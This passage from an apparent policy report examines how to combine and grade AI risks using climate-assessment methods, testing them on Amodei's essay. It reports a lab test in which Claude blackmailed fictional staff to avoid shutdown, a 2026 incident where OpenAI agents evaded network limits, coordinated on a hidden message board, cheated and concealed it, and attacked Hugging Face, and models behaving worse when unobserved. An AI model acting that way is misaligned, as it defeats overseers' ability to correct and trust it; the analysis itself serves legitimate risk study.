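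The IPCC has dealt with this problem mainly by describing how risks are connected. Its 2022 report covers compound risks, in which several hazards strike together, and cascading risks, in which one harm sets off another. For example, heat and drought ruin harvests, heat also makes farm workers less productive, and together these effects raise food prices and cut household incomes. The report does not combine these risks into one total, and its burning embers diagrams still show one risk at a time.

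An AI assessment could do much the same by listing, beside each risk, the two or three others that would most increase its probability or its damage. For the hospital attack, the list might include leaked AI systems and a health service already short of staff. The minister could then see where one safeguard, such as spare hospital capacity, would reduce several risks, though the lists would not produce a total.

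### Putting a price on harm: the social cost of carbon

An assessor who knows which harms may happen together still needs a common unit to add them up. The best-developed example is climate economists' social cost of carbon, which *Intergenerational Equitable Climate Change Mitigation* (2023) defines as the cost of emitting one additional unit of carbon. To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with a little more carbon dioxide. They put a price on the extra damage in each future year, convert it to today's money and add up the yearly amounts.

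Converting future damage to today's money is called discounting. The choice of discount rate is a key reason that estimates differ, according to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2023). A standard formula for the rate is

r = δ + ηg

where δ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of income, and η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. With growth of 2 percent, an economist who sets δ at zero and η at 1 gets a rate of 2 percent. One who sets δ at 2 percent and η at 1.5 gets 5 percent. Damage of £1 million in a hundred years is worth £138,000 today at the lower rate and £7,600 at the higher one.

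Economists who favour a positive δ argue that people prefer benefits now and that policy should respect this. Their critics reply that suffering matters just as much if it happens later. For an AI risk assessment that looks five years ahead, the dispute is minor, since £1 million of damage in the fifth year is worth £906,000 at the lower rate and £784,000 at the higher. It matters much more for a loss of public trust whose worst effects come in fifty years.

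Economists also disagree about whether to give more weight to poor people's losses. If the value of an extra pound is inversely proportional to income, losing £100 hurts someone who earns £2,000 a year ten times as much as someone who earns £20,000, and an analyst could weight the losses accordingly. Opponents of weighting say that governments can help poor people more cheaply through taxes and aid than through a carbon price. This argument is good where those taxes and aid exist, but much weaker between countries, where there is little of either.

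Extreme outcomes can overwhelm the whole calculation, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued. Suppose a £1 billion loss has a 10 percent chance, and each loss ten times larger is only five times less likely:

| Loss | Chance | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 10% | £100 million |
| £10 billion | 2% | £200 million |
| £100 billion | 0.4% | £400 million |
| £1 trillion | 0.08% | £800 million |

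Each row adds twice as much as the one before, so the total depends mostly on where the analyst stops. An analyst who includes human extinction has to assign it a value, and that value may determine the total. Many AI risk assessments would have this problem.

AI risk also has no unit equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. An extra tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but one more AI system may do no harm or a great deal. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) may offer a more useful lesson. It calculates a separate social cost of carbon for each of 79,272 respondents, based on their time and risk preferences. An AI assessor could likewise publish the spread of totals that different people's values produce, instead of choosing one set of values and hiding the choice.

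### Multi-criteria analysis

Multi-criteria analysis combines harms without converting them all to money. The assessor chooses criteria, scores each risk on each criterion, weights the criteria, and adds up the weighted scores. The intervals between scores must be meaningful, so ordinal severity levels can't be used.

In this invented example, the scores measure expected harm over five years on a scale from 0 to 100, and the weights apply to deaths, lost income and damage to institutions, in that order.

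| Risk | Deaths | Lost income | Institutions | Total, weights 50/30/20 | Total, weights 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital attacks | 80 | 20 | 30 | 52 | 46 |
| Mass job loss | 20 | 90 | 50 | 47 | 54 |

With the first set of weights, the hospital attacks are worse. Moving ten points of weight from deaths to income reverses the order on the same evidence. If the weight for institutions stays at 20, the order changes when the weight for deaths is about 46. Two reasonable people could easily choose weights on either side of that value, and readers could not tell from the published total why they disagreed.

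Weights also depend on the range of each scale, which makes them easy to misunderstand. A weight of 50 for deaths means that going from 0 to 100 on the deaths scale is as bad as going from 0 to 100 on both other scales together. It does not mean that deaths are half of what matters. Suppose 100 originally stood for 10,000 expected deaths, and the assessor stretches the scale so that it stands for 20,000. The deaths scores fall to 40 for the attacks and 10 for job loss. If nobody adjusts the weights of 50/30/20, the totals become 32 for the attacks and 42 for job loss, and their order reverses even though only the scale has changed. People therefore need to know what 0 and 100 stand for on each scale before they set weights.

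### Deciding without agreed weights

Some rankings stay the same whatever the weights are. Suppose a third risk, a leak of students' records, scores 5, 10 and 20. It is less bad than the other two on every criterion, so no set of weights can put it above them. This is called dominance, and checking for it is the safest way to shorten a long list. Dominance ranks fewer pairs of risks as the number of criteria grows. If scores on different criteria were unrelated, one risk would dominate the other in a quarter of pairs with three criteria, but in only one pair in 64 with seven.

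People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree on a range. If everyone gives institutions a weight of 20 and deaths a weight between 50 and 70, the hospital attacks always rank as worse. If the range for deaths is 40 to 60, either risk could rank as worse. The assessor should then leave the two risks unranked and say that the order depends on whether deaths deserve a weight above or below 46. This is more useful to a minister than a total, because it identifies the value judgment that someone has to make.

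Governments can also set a minimum standard for each kind of harm. They might require the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 1,000 people to stay below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a five-point rise in unemployment within three years to stay below 1 in 100. A low risk of job loss could not then offset a high risk of mass death. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that fixing limits in advance helps to prevent motivated reasoning about what is acceptable, but may also tempt companies to produce artificially low risk estimates.

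Minimum standards still require value judgments, since someone has to choose the limits. They also treat a risk just above the limit very differently from one just below it. Their advantage is that people can debate each standard separately, without first agreeing how many lost jobs are as bad as one death.

### The risk report card

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook that produces a combined result for a single AI system. It adapts the nuclear industry's method of splitting accidents into smaller events. Assessors work through the system's capabilities, knowledge, access to tools and possible effects on society. For each, they write scenarios that trace the steps from the system to a harm.

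Assessors give every scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a tenfold range of odds. A table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a scenario with at least 40,000 deaths and a 1 to 10 percent chance of happening is level 7. The report card shows the highest level in each group of scenarios and the highest overall. It also sorts the results into six kinds of social damage, including economic collapse and the breakdown of government. Assessors can also examine pairs of features that are more dangerous together, and the card reports these second-order risks in a separate column.

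Taking the maximum avoids several of the problems above. The bioweapon can appear in two groups without raising the overall result, and assessors don't have to assume the scenarios are independent. A low risk score in one area also can't offset a high one in another.

But the maximum ignores how many dangerous scenarios there are. If a system has one scenario with a 5 percent chance of 40,000 deaths, its level is 7. If it has ten such scenarios and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 40 percent. A single scenario with that likelihood and the same death toll would be level 8, but the card would still show 7. An assessor could lower a result by splitting one likely scenario into many unlikely ones. A second table in the workbook, which lists the scenarios by severity and likelihood, helps a careful reader notice this.

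The card can also overstate risk, because the method keeps the highest estimate when assessors still disagree after discussion. A larger team therefore tends to produce a higher score, even if its members are no more worried on average.

The severity table also contains implicit weights. At each of the three lowest levels, one death corresponds to $10 million of damage and to roughly 300 people out of work for a year or more. At the fourth level, the thresholds are 40,000 deaths and $40 billion, so one death corresponds to only $1 million. The job-loss threshold at the fifth level is 15,000 people, which must be a misprint because the threshold at the fourth is 12 million. This error could put a scenario of mass unemployment at the wrong level.

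Wisakanto and colleagues write that a single figure for a whole system hides how its risks differ and interact. They want readers to consult the full record of scenarios and reasons, which is the right way to use the card. The overall maximum is useful as a warning, but it does not measure the total danger.

### Whether benefits can offset harms

Almost every AI system that can do harm can also do good, so a company may argue that the benefits outweigh the risks. The social cost of carbon already includes such offsets, because it counts the losses from warming minus any gains. *The Social Cost of Carbon* gives a 2.2 percent chance that the result is negative, meaning that an extra tonne emitted does net good. Even if there were a net gain, people whose homes flooded would still be worse off.

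A benefit should count against a risk only if avoiding the risk would mean losing the benefit. Suppose an AI system would save 5,000 lives a year by helping doctors, but would also help criminals kill 1,000 people. If the developer could give doctors access without giving it to criminals, the 5,000 lives saved would not justify the 1,000 deaths. The fair comparison is between open release and restricted release, which may save nearly as many patients.

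It also matters who gains and who loses. A patient who accepts a risky operation bears the risk and gets the benefit. When automation causes job losses, the gains and losses can fall on different people, but compensation is at least possible. If automation brings £50 billion to owners and customers and costs workers £20 billion, the winners could repay the workers in full and still be £30 billion better off. Many economists would call this an improvement even if nobody paid. But without payment the workers still bear the loss, so an assessor should count it as offset only where a government or employer has a funded plan to compensate them. Nobody can compensate the dead, and it is hard to see what payment would make up for an election result that people no longer believe.

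The people who decide which AI risks to accept are often not the ones who would be harmed. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the wider public most vulnerable to AI risks, and gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments most of the responsibility for addressing them. A developer that weighs benefits against harms is therefore partly weighing its own profits against other people's losses. It should report the benefits and harms separately for each group affected, and let a body that answers to the people at risk decide whether the benefits justify the harms.

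## Testing the methods on AI risk assessments that span all four kinds

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses all four kinds of risk on the minister's list, which makes it a good test of the climate methods. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. Ministers read what the heads of AI companies write, and they need to know which of the essay's claims they could compare with one another and which they could check later, even though nobody expects an essay urging action to give a confidence level for every claim.

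### What the essay claims

The essay treats two kinds of misuse separately, which gives five sets of claims:

| Risk | Main claim | Period | Severity | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Flaws in training could turn powerful AI against people | Once powerful AI exists | Up to human extinction | "Measurable", but not inevitable | Mostly laboratory tests |
| Misuse for destruction | AI could guide unskilled people through making a biological weapon | "A few years" | Possibly millions of deaths | A "serious risk" of a major attack | Anthropic's tests of how much its models help |
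| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company could use AI to rule by force | None given | Up to a global dictatorship | None given | Existing surveillance, drones in Ukraine |
| Economic disruption | AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs | One to five years | An unprecedented shock | Amodei would "bet pretty strongly" against the usual recovery | Speed of AI progress, economic history |
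| Indirect effects | Unhealthy dependence on AI, loss of purpose, rash changes to human biology | None given | Varies | None given | Early reports of "AI psychosis" and suicides |

Three of the five rows contain a judgment of likelihood, despite Amodei's disclaimer about it. One minister could take "serious risk" to mean a 5 percent chance and another a 40 percent chance, and they might never notice that they disagreed.

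Most of the claims also depend on the arrival of "powerful AI", by which Amodei means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work unaided for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. He assumes a "decent chance" that they arrive within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few.

A probability for any of these harms therefore has two parts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of powerful AI by 2030 at 80 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a certain disaster at 10 percent. Another expert puts the same chances at 20 and 40 percent. Both overall estimates are 8 percent, although the experts disagree about both parts. If powerful AI appeared tomorrow, the first expert's estimate would rise to 10 percent and the second's to 40. An assessor should ask for the two parts separately.

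The essay also compares some risks. Amodei ranks biological attacks above cyberattacks because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them. A critic can dispute either reason. Amodei also thinks people should probably worry substantially more about established powers seizing control than about small groups bent on destruction. He does not say in what way that danger is worse, so a critic has less to examine.

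The wording of the job claim changes within the essay. In the main text, AI "could displace" half of entry-level office jobs, while in a footnote it "will disrupt" them. "Will" is much stronger than "could", but a disrupted job may still exist in a changed form. The five-year period might start in 2025, when Amodei first made the prediction, or in January 2026.

### Four events that someone could check

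To grade claims like these, an assessor has to turn each one into an event that people could later agree had or had not happened. These four could stand for the four kinds of risk, all with a deadline at the end of 2030:

- Autonomy: AI agents that their operators cannot stop cause more than a million deaths.
- Misuse: someone uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills more than a million people.
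- Economic: the United States has half as many entry-level office jobs as in January 2026.
- Indirect: one adult in ten depends on a chatbot in a way that damages their health.

This leaves out a lot, including dictatorship, extreme concentration of wealth, the loss of purpose and the minister's worry about public trust. In the essay, Amodei comes closest to discussing that worry when he covers AI propaganda under seizing power. A full assessment might need twenty or thirty events.

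The next table applies the climate methods to the four kinds of AI risk. The evidence and agreement columns grade only the first step towards each event, such as agents breaking their restrictions, because that is the part researchers can study now. The grades are illustrative. "Ask experts" marks entries that only expert elicitation could supply, and "no basis" marks entries that nobody can responsibly supply at present.

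| Risk | Severity by type of harm | Likelihood of the event | Evidence for the first step | Agreement on the first step | Reversibility | What would change the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Deaths: over 1 million. Institutions: ask experts | No basis | Robust | High on the facts, low on the cause | Deaths: none. Lost control: no basis | Whether agents still break out of well-secured tests |
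| Misuse | Deaths: over 1 million. Money: ask experts | Ask experts | Medium | Medium | Deaths: none | Safe trials of how far novices get with and without AI |
| Economic | Income: wages lost. Institutions: ask experts | Ask experts | Limited | Medium | Partial; ask experts | Hiring of beginners in 2027 and 2028 |
| Indirect | Health: ask experts. Institutions: no basis | No basis | Limited | No basis | Ask experts | A trial that limits chatbot use for some people |

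Evidence alone cannot fill any cell in the likelihood column. The autonomy row has the best evidence for a first step but no basis for a probability, so a minister who took "robust" to mean "probable" would badly misread it.

### Autonomy: the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In January, most of the evidence for autonomy risk came from laboratories. In one experiment that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown.

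By September there was a case involving real systems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the first thematic brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, covers events between May and July 2026 in which AI agents acted without a human directing the individual steps. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, the agents got round network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another AI company, Hugging Face.

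The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an independent investigation by METR found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly over six days in July. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they looked for a way past a common hacking test. Given METR's findings and the disclosures from both companies, the evidence that agents can break restrictions and conceal having done so deserves the grade "robust".

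The cause is in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had built them to do, taking harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They blame the company and consider corporate liability a better answer than a technical fix. They also object that the brief describes agents as "willingly" making a sacrifice for the group, although it states elsewhere that words such as "cheat" do not imply humanlike minds.

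The objection to the language is fair, but the panel agrees with its critics about the cause more than they suggest. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity was neglected. The panel worries more that today's training may give agents aims their developers never chose, and that agents may then deliberately break safety rules and hide it.

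These explanations lead to different predictions. If careless security was the only cause, well-secured test environments should prevent such incidents even as agents improve. If training also contributed, more capable agents should keep finding ways out. A good test result would be weaker evidence than a bad one, because models can sometimes recognise a test. Amodei reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it no longer thought it was being tested, it behaved worse.

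None of this yields a probability for a million deaths. The panel defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer count on steering, limiting or stopping an autonomous AI system. It gives no probability or date for a severe case, but it doesn't treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Experts have estimated probabilities, such as the Delphi panel's 17 percent for a catastrophe from AI that pursues its own goals. An assessor can report these estimates as opinions beside the table, but they don't belong in a column that readers will take for a finding.

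### Misuse: how many people would try?

Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might double or triple the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. This laboratory finding is useful, though Anthropic was testing its own products. It measures how much AI helps each attacker, whereas Amodei's argument depends more on how many attackers there would be.

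The argument is that people with the skill to make such a weapon rarely want to, because they tend to have disciplined lives and a lot to lose. AI could give the skill to people who do want to. Suppose 10,000 people have the skill today and each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it. The expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI extends the skill to 10 million people, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of using it, the expected number is 100. That ten-thousandfold increase is far larger than the effect of doubling or tripling each attacker's chances of success.

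Amodei thinks the best objection, which he rarely hears, is that unskilled people who want to kill may not have the patience for months of work, even with AI to guide them. If each of the 100 had only a one in a thousand chance of persisting, the expected number would fall to 0.1. That is still ten times today's figure, but it depends on a guess about persistence that no test of an AI model can improve.

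Elicitation suits this row better than the autonomy row, because there are people with relevant knowledge of most of the steps. Terrorism analysts know something about attackers' motives and patience, and biologists know where amateurs fail. The estimate also depends on defences. Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. Compulsory screening of orders could lower the risk without any change in AI, so experts need to be told whether to assume it.

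### Jobs and dependence on chatbots

For the economic row, the assessor can measure how much ground young Americans have lost in the occupations most exposed to AI, but research has not yet established how much of that loss AI caused.

Amodei gives four reasons to expect a worse outcome for workers than with earlier technologies. AI is improving faster, it covers a much wider range of mental work, it overtakes less able workers first and then more able ones, and developers quickly fix the weaknesses that would have left tasks for people. The second reason is probably the strongest. If a technology replaced only junior lawyers, they could try finance or consulting, but those jobs need similar abilities, so AI may take over all three at once.

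Economists who doubt the forecast can point out that firms may adopt AI slowly. Amodei accepts this, and says it is why the jobs forecast allows up to five years even though powerful AI may arrive sooner. Assessors could therefore ask experts about adoption separately. They should also ask how many displaced workers would find other jobs, because that determines how reversible the harm is.

The indirect row has the weakest support. Bengio and colleagues report that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of a mental health crisis. This alarming number doesn't show that chatbots cause the crises, because many people in any very large population would show such signs without a chatbot, and people in distress may be more likely to use one. Chatbots could also be harming some users and helping others, and a count can't separate these effects. As an example of help, Amodei describes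 a sister who found Claude more supportive than doctors during a difficult pregnancy.

A trial could provide better evidence. Researchers might recruit 2,000 regular users, limit chatbot use for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' health after six months. This could establish whether heavy use does harm on average, though not whether a tenth of adults will become dependent by 2030. Experts asked for a probability before such a trial would mostly give their first impressions.

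### Who should do the judging

Someone has to choose the events, grade the evidence and decide when to leave a cell empty. At the IPCC, experts assess the evidence, but governments help to define the questions and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later. However, this process is slow and risks obstruction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years and that approval is becoming harder.

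Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for AI because the industry is concentrated in a few countries. The United States alone has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters, according to a United Nations transcript of the July launch. A government in that position would have a strong commercial reason to soften findings about its own companies.

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members, but they serve in a personal capacity, and neither governments nor the UN approve their findings. They publish a report every year. Between reports they can issue briefs, which receive less scientific scrutiny. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, during the negotiations developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel, and richer countries firmly opposed it. The founding resolution left open how the panel would decide its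 rules of procedure.

The panel's independence has two weak points. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, that the panel has not shown how it understands and secures its independence. The panel could answer part of this criticism by publishing who graded each finding and barring members from grading findings about their employers.

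The second weak point is the line between science and advocacy. The panel makes no policy recommendations, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told reporters in July that making them would politicise its work. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Bengio urged the Security Council to support licensing of advanced AI. Scientists are entitled to political opinions, but a government that opposes licensing may now find it easier to dismiss the panel's findings. An assessment could reduce this problem by assigning the grading to people who take no public position on the remedies.

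Requiring consensus can also hide what most members of a panel think. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, called the July report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because it contains only what 40 people could agree on. Suppose 39 members put the chance of some harm at 5 percent or more, and one puts it at 0.1 percent. The highest minimum they could all sign is 0.1 percent, and a minister would learn almost nothing from it about the panel's views. A negotiated text is also not always a floor, since members who think a risk is small may have given way too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a mandate to document disagreements as well as consensus, so the panel could publish the spread of its members' views.

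The third model is company self-assessment. In its Code of Practice, the EU asks developers of the most advanced AI systems to estimate and model systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define the "state of the art" methods it calls for, and that experts disagree about what they are. One developer might simulate the cost of cyberattacks while another rates scenarios on a severity scale, and a regulator could not compare the results. Leaving the choice of method open lets developers adopt better methods as researchers invent them. The EU could keep that freedom and still ask every developer to report on the same few events.

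Companies have the best data, since they hold the records of what their agents did and can test systems before release. They also have the strongest reason to interpret those records in their own favor. In the Hugging Face case, the estimate rose from one or two attacking agents to about 700 after an outside review. Even a frank assessor may underestimate the risk from their own industry. Amodei, who admits that the subject is awkward for the head of an AI company, lists four groups that might use AI to seize power "in order of severity", and puts AI companies last. That order may be right, but a minister would want an independent assessment of it.

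A sensible arrangement would have companies hand over their records and test results, an independent panel grade the evidence and publish its disagreements, and governments help choose the events and decide how much each one matters. Governments could comment publicly on a draft but not veto a grade. This would give them less stake in the result than they have at the IPCC, so they might ignore it more readily, but a veto seems more dangerous when so few countries lead the AI industry.

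### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but if they wait until it is conclusive, they may miss the chance to prevent the harm. The UN panel puts this problem, which Bengio calls the evidence dilemma, at the centre of its July report. The job forecast shows how it arises. Entry-level jobs could halve over five years at a steady rate of about 13 percent a year, or the losses could start small and double every year:

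| After | Jobs lost, steady rate | Jobs lost, doubling losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | 2% |
| 2 years | 24% | 5% |
| 3 years | 34% | 11% |
| 4 years | 43% | 24% |
| 5 years | 50% | 50% |

On the steady path, the minister would know within a year or two. On the doubling path, the loss after two years would be small enough that a weak economy could explain it. If the minister waited for a loss of 24 percent and then began a two-year retraining scheme, half the jobs would be gone before anyone finished it.

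Amodei proposes starting with laws that require companies to disclose their tests and safety practices, then adding stricter rules if the evidence grows stronger. This limits the burden of regulation if the danger turns out to be small, which matters because the rules would also bind people who reasonably doubt the danger. The approach works for risks that build up visibly, but it is less suited to a biological attack, because the first conclusive evidence might be the attack itself.

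Governments can act earlier if they decide in advance what evidence would be enough. A minister might commit to fund retraining if entry-level office jobs fall by 5 percent within two years and a survey of employers links at least half of the fall to AI. The scheme would sometimes start after a false alarm, and the minister would have to accept that beforehand. The table's last column could be used this way, with a numerical threshold and a planned response added to each entry.

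Formal assessment can be faster than the IPCC's. The IPCC's cycle is clearly too slow for this work, largely because it involves reviewing thousands of studies and negotiating with governments. The UN panel published its September brief less than four weeks after METR's findings appeared, and wrote its entire preliminary report in about a month and a half. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests reports twice a year, with special reports on urgent topics. Faster work can be less reliable, since the panel released the September brief unedited and fewer people had checked it. Assessors could reduce this problem by changing definitions and severity levels only every few years, while updating a row as soon as something in its last column happens.

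### Well-studied risks and convincing tables

A system that grades evidence may favour the risks that researchers have studied most. A minister with money for one programme might choose the risk with the strongest evidence, although others could be more dangerous. The bias is also systematic. Industry funds much AI research, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that this funding skews research towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. According to *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026), only about 2 percent of AI research originates in Africa, so harms that appear there first may go unrecorded for years.

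Separate columns for evidence and likelihood show readers that "limited" describes the research and not the danger. The assessor can also sort the rows by severity and treat "no basis" beside a very severe harm as a reason to fund research. But no layout can replace missing studies. A risk that nobody has noticed will not have a row, and Amodei describes the last part of the essay as a catchall for such "unknown unknowns".

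Guesses also look more authoritative in a table. The word "medium" in a cell looks like a measurement, even if two people chose it in an informal conversation. Prose hides guesses too, as the "serious risk" of a biological attack shows, but readers tend to recognise an essay as one person's opinion. They may copy a table into a briefing without the paragraph that explains it, so "ask experts" and "no basis" belong in the cells rather than in a footnote.

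Assessors can also measure how much guesswork a table contains by having two teams fill it in independently from the same sources. If both teams graded the evidence on misuse as "medium", the grade would deserve some trust. If one wrote "limited" and the other "robust", the published table should show both grades. A table with four rows and six columns of judgments might take each team a week.
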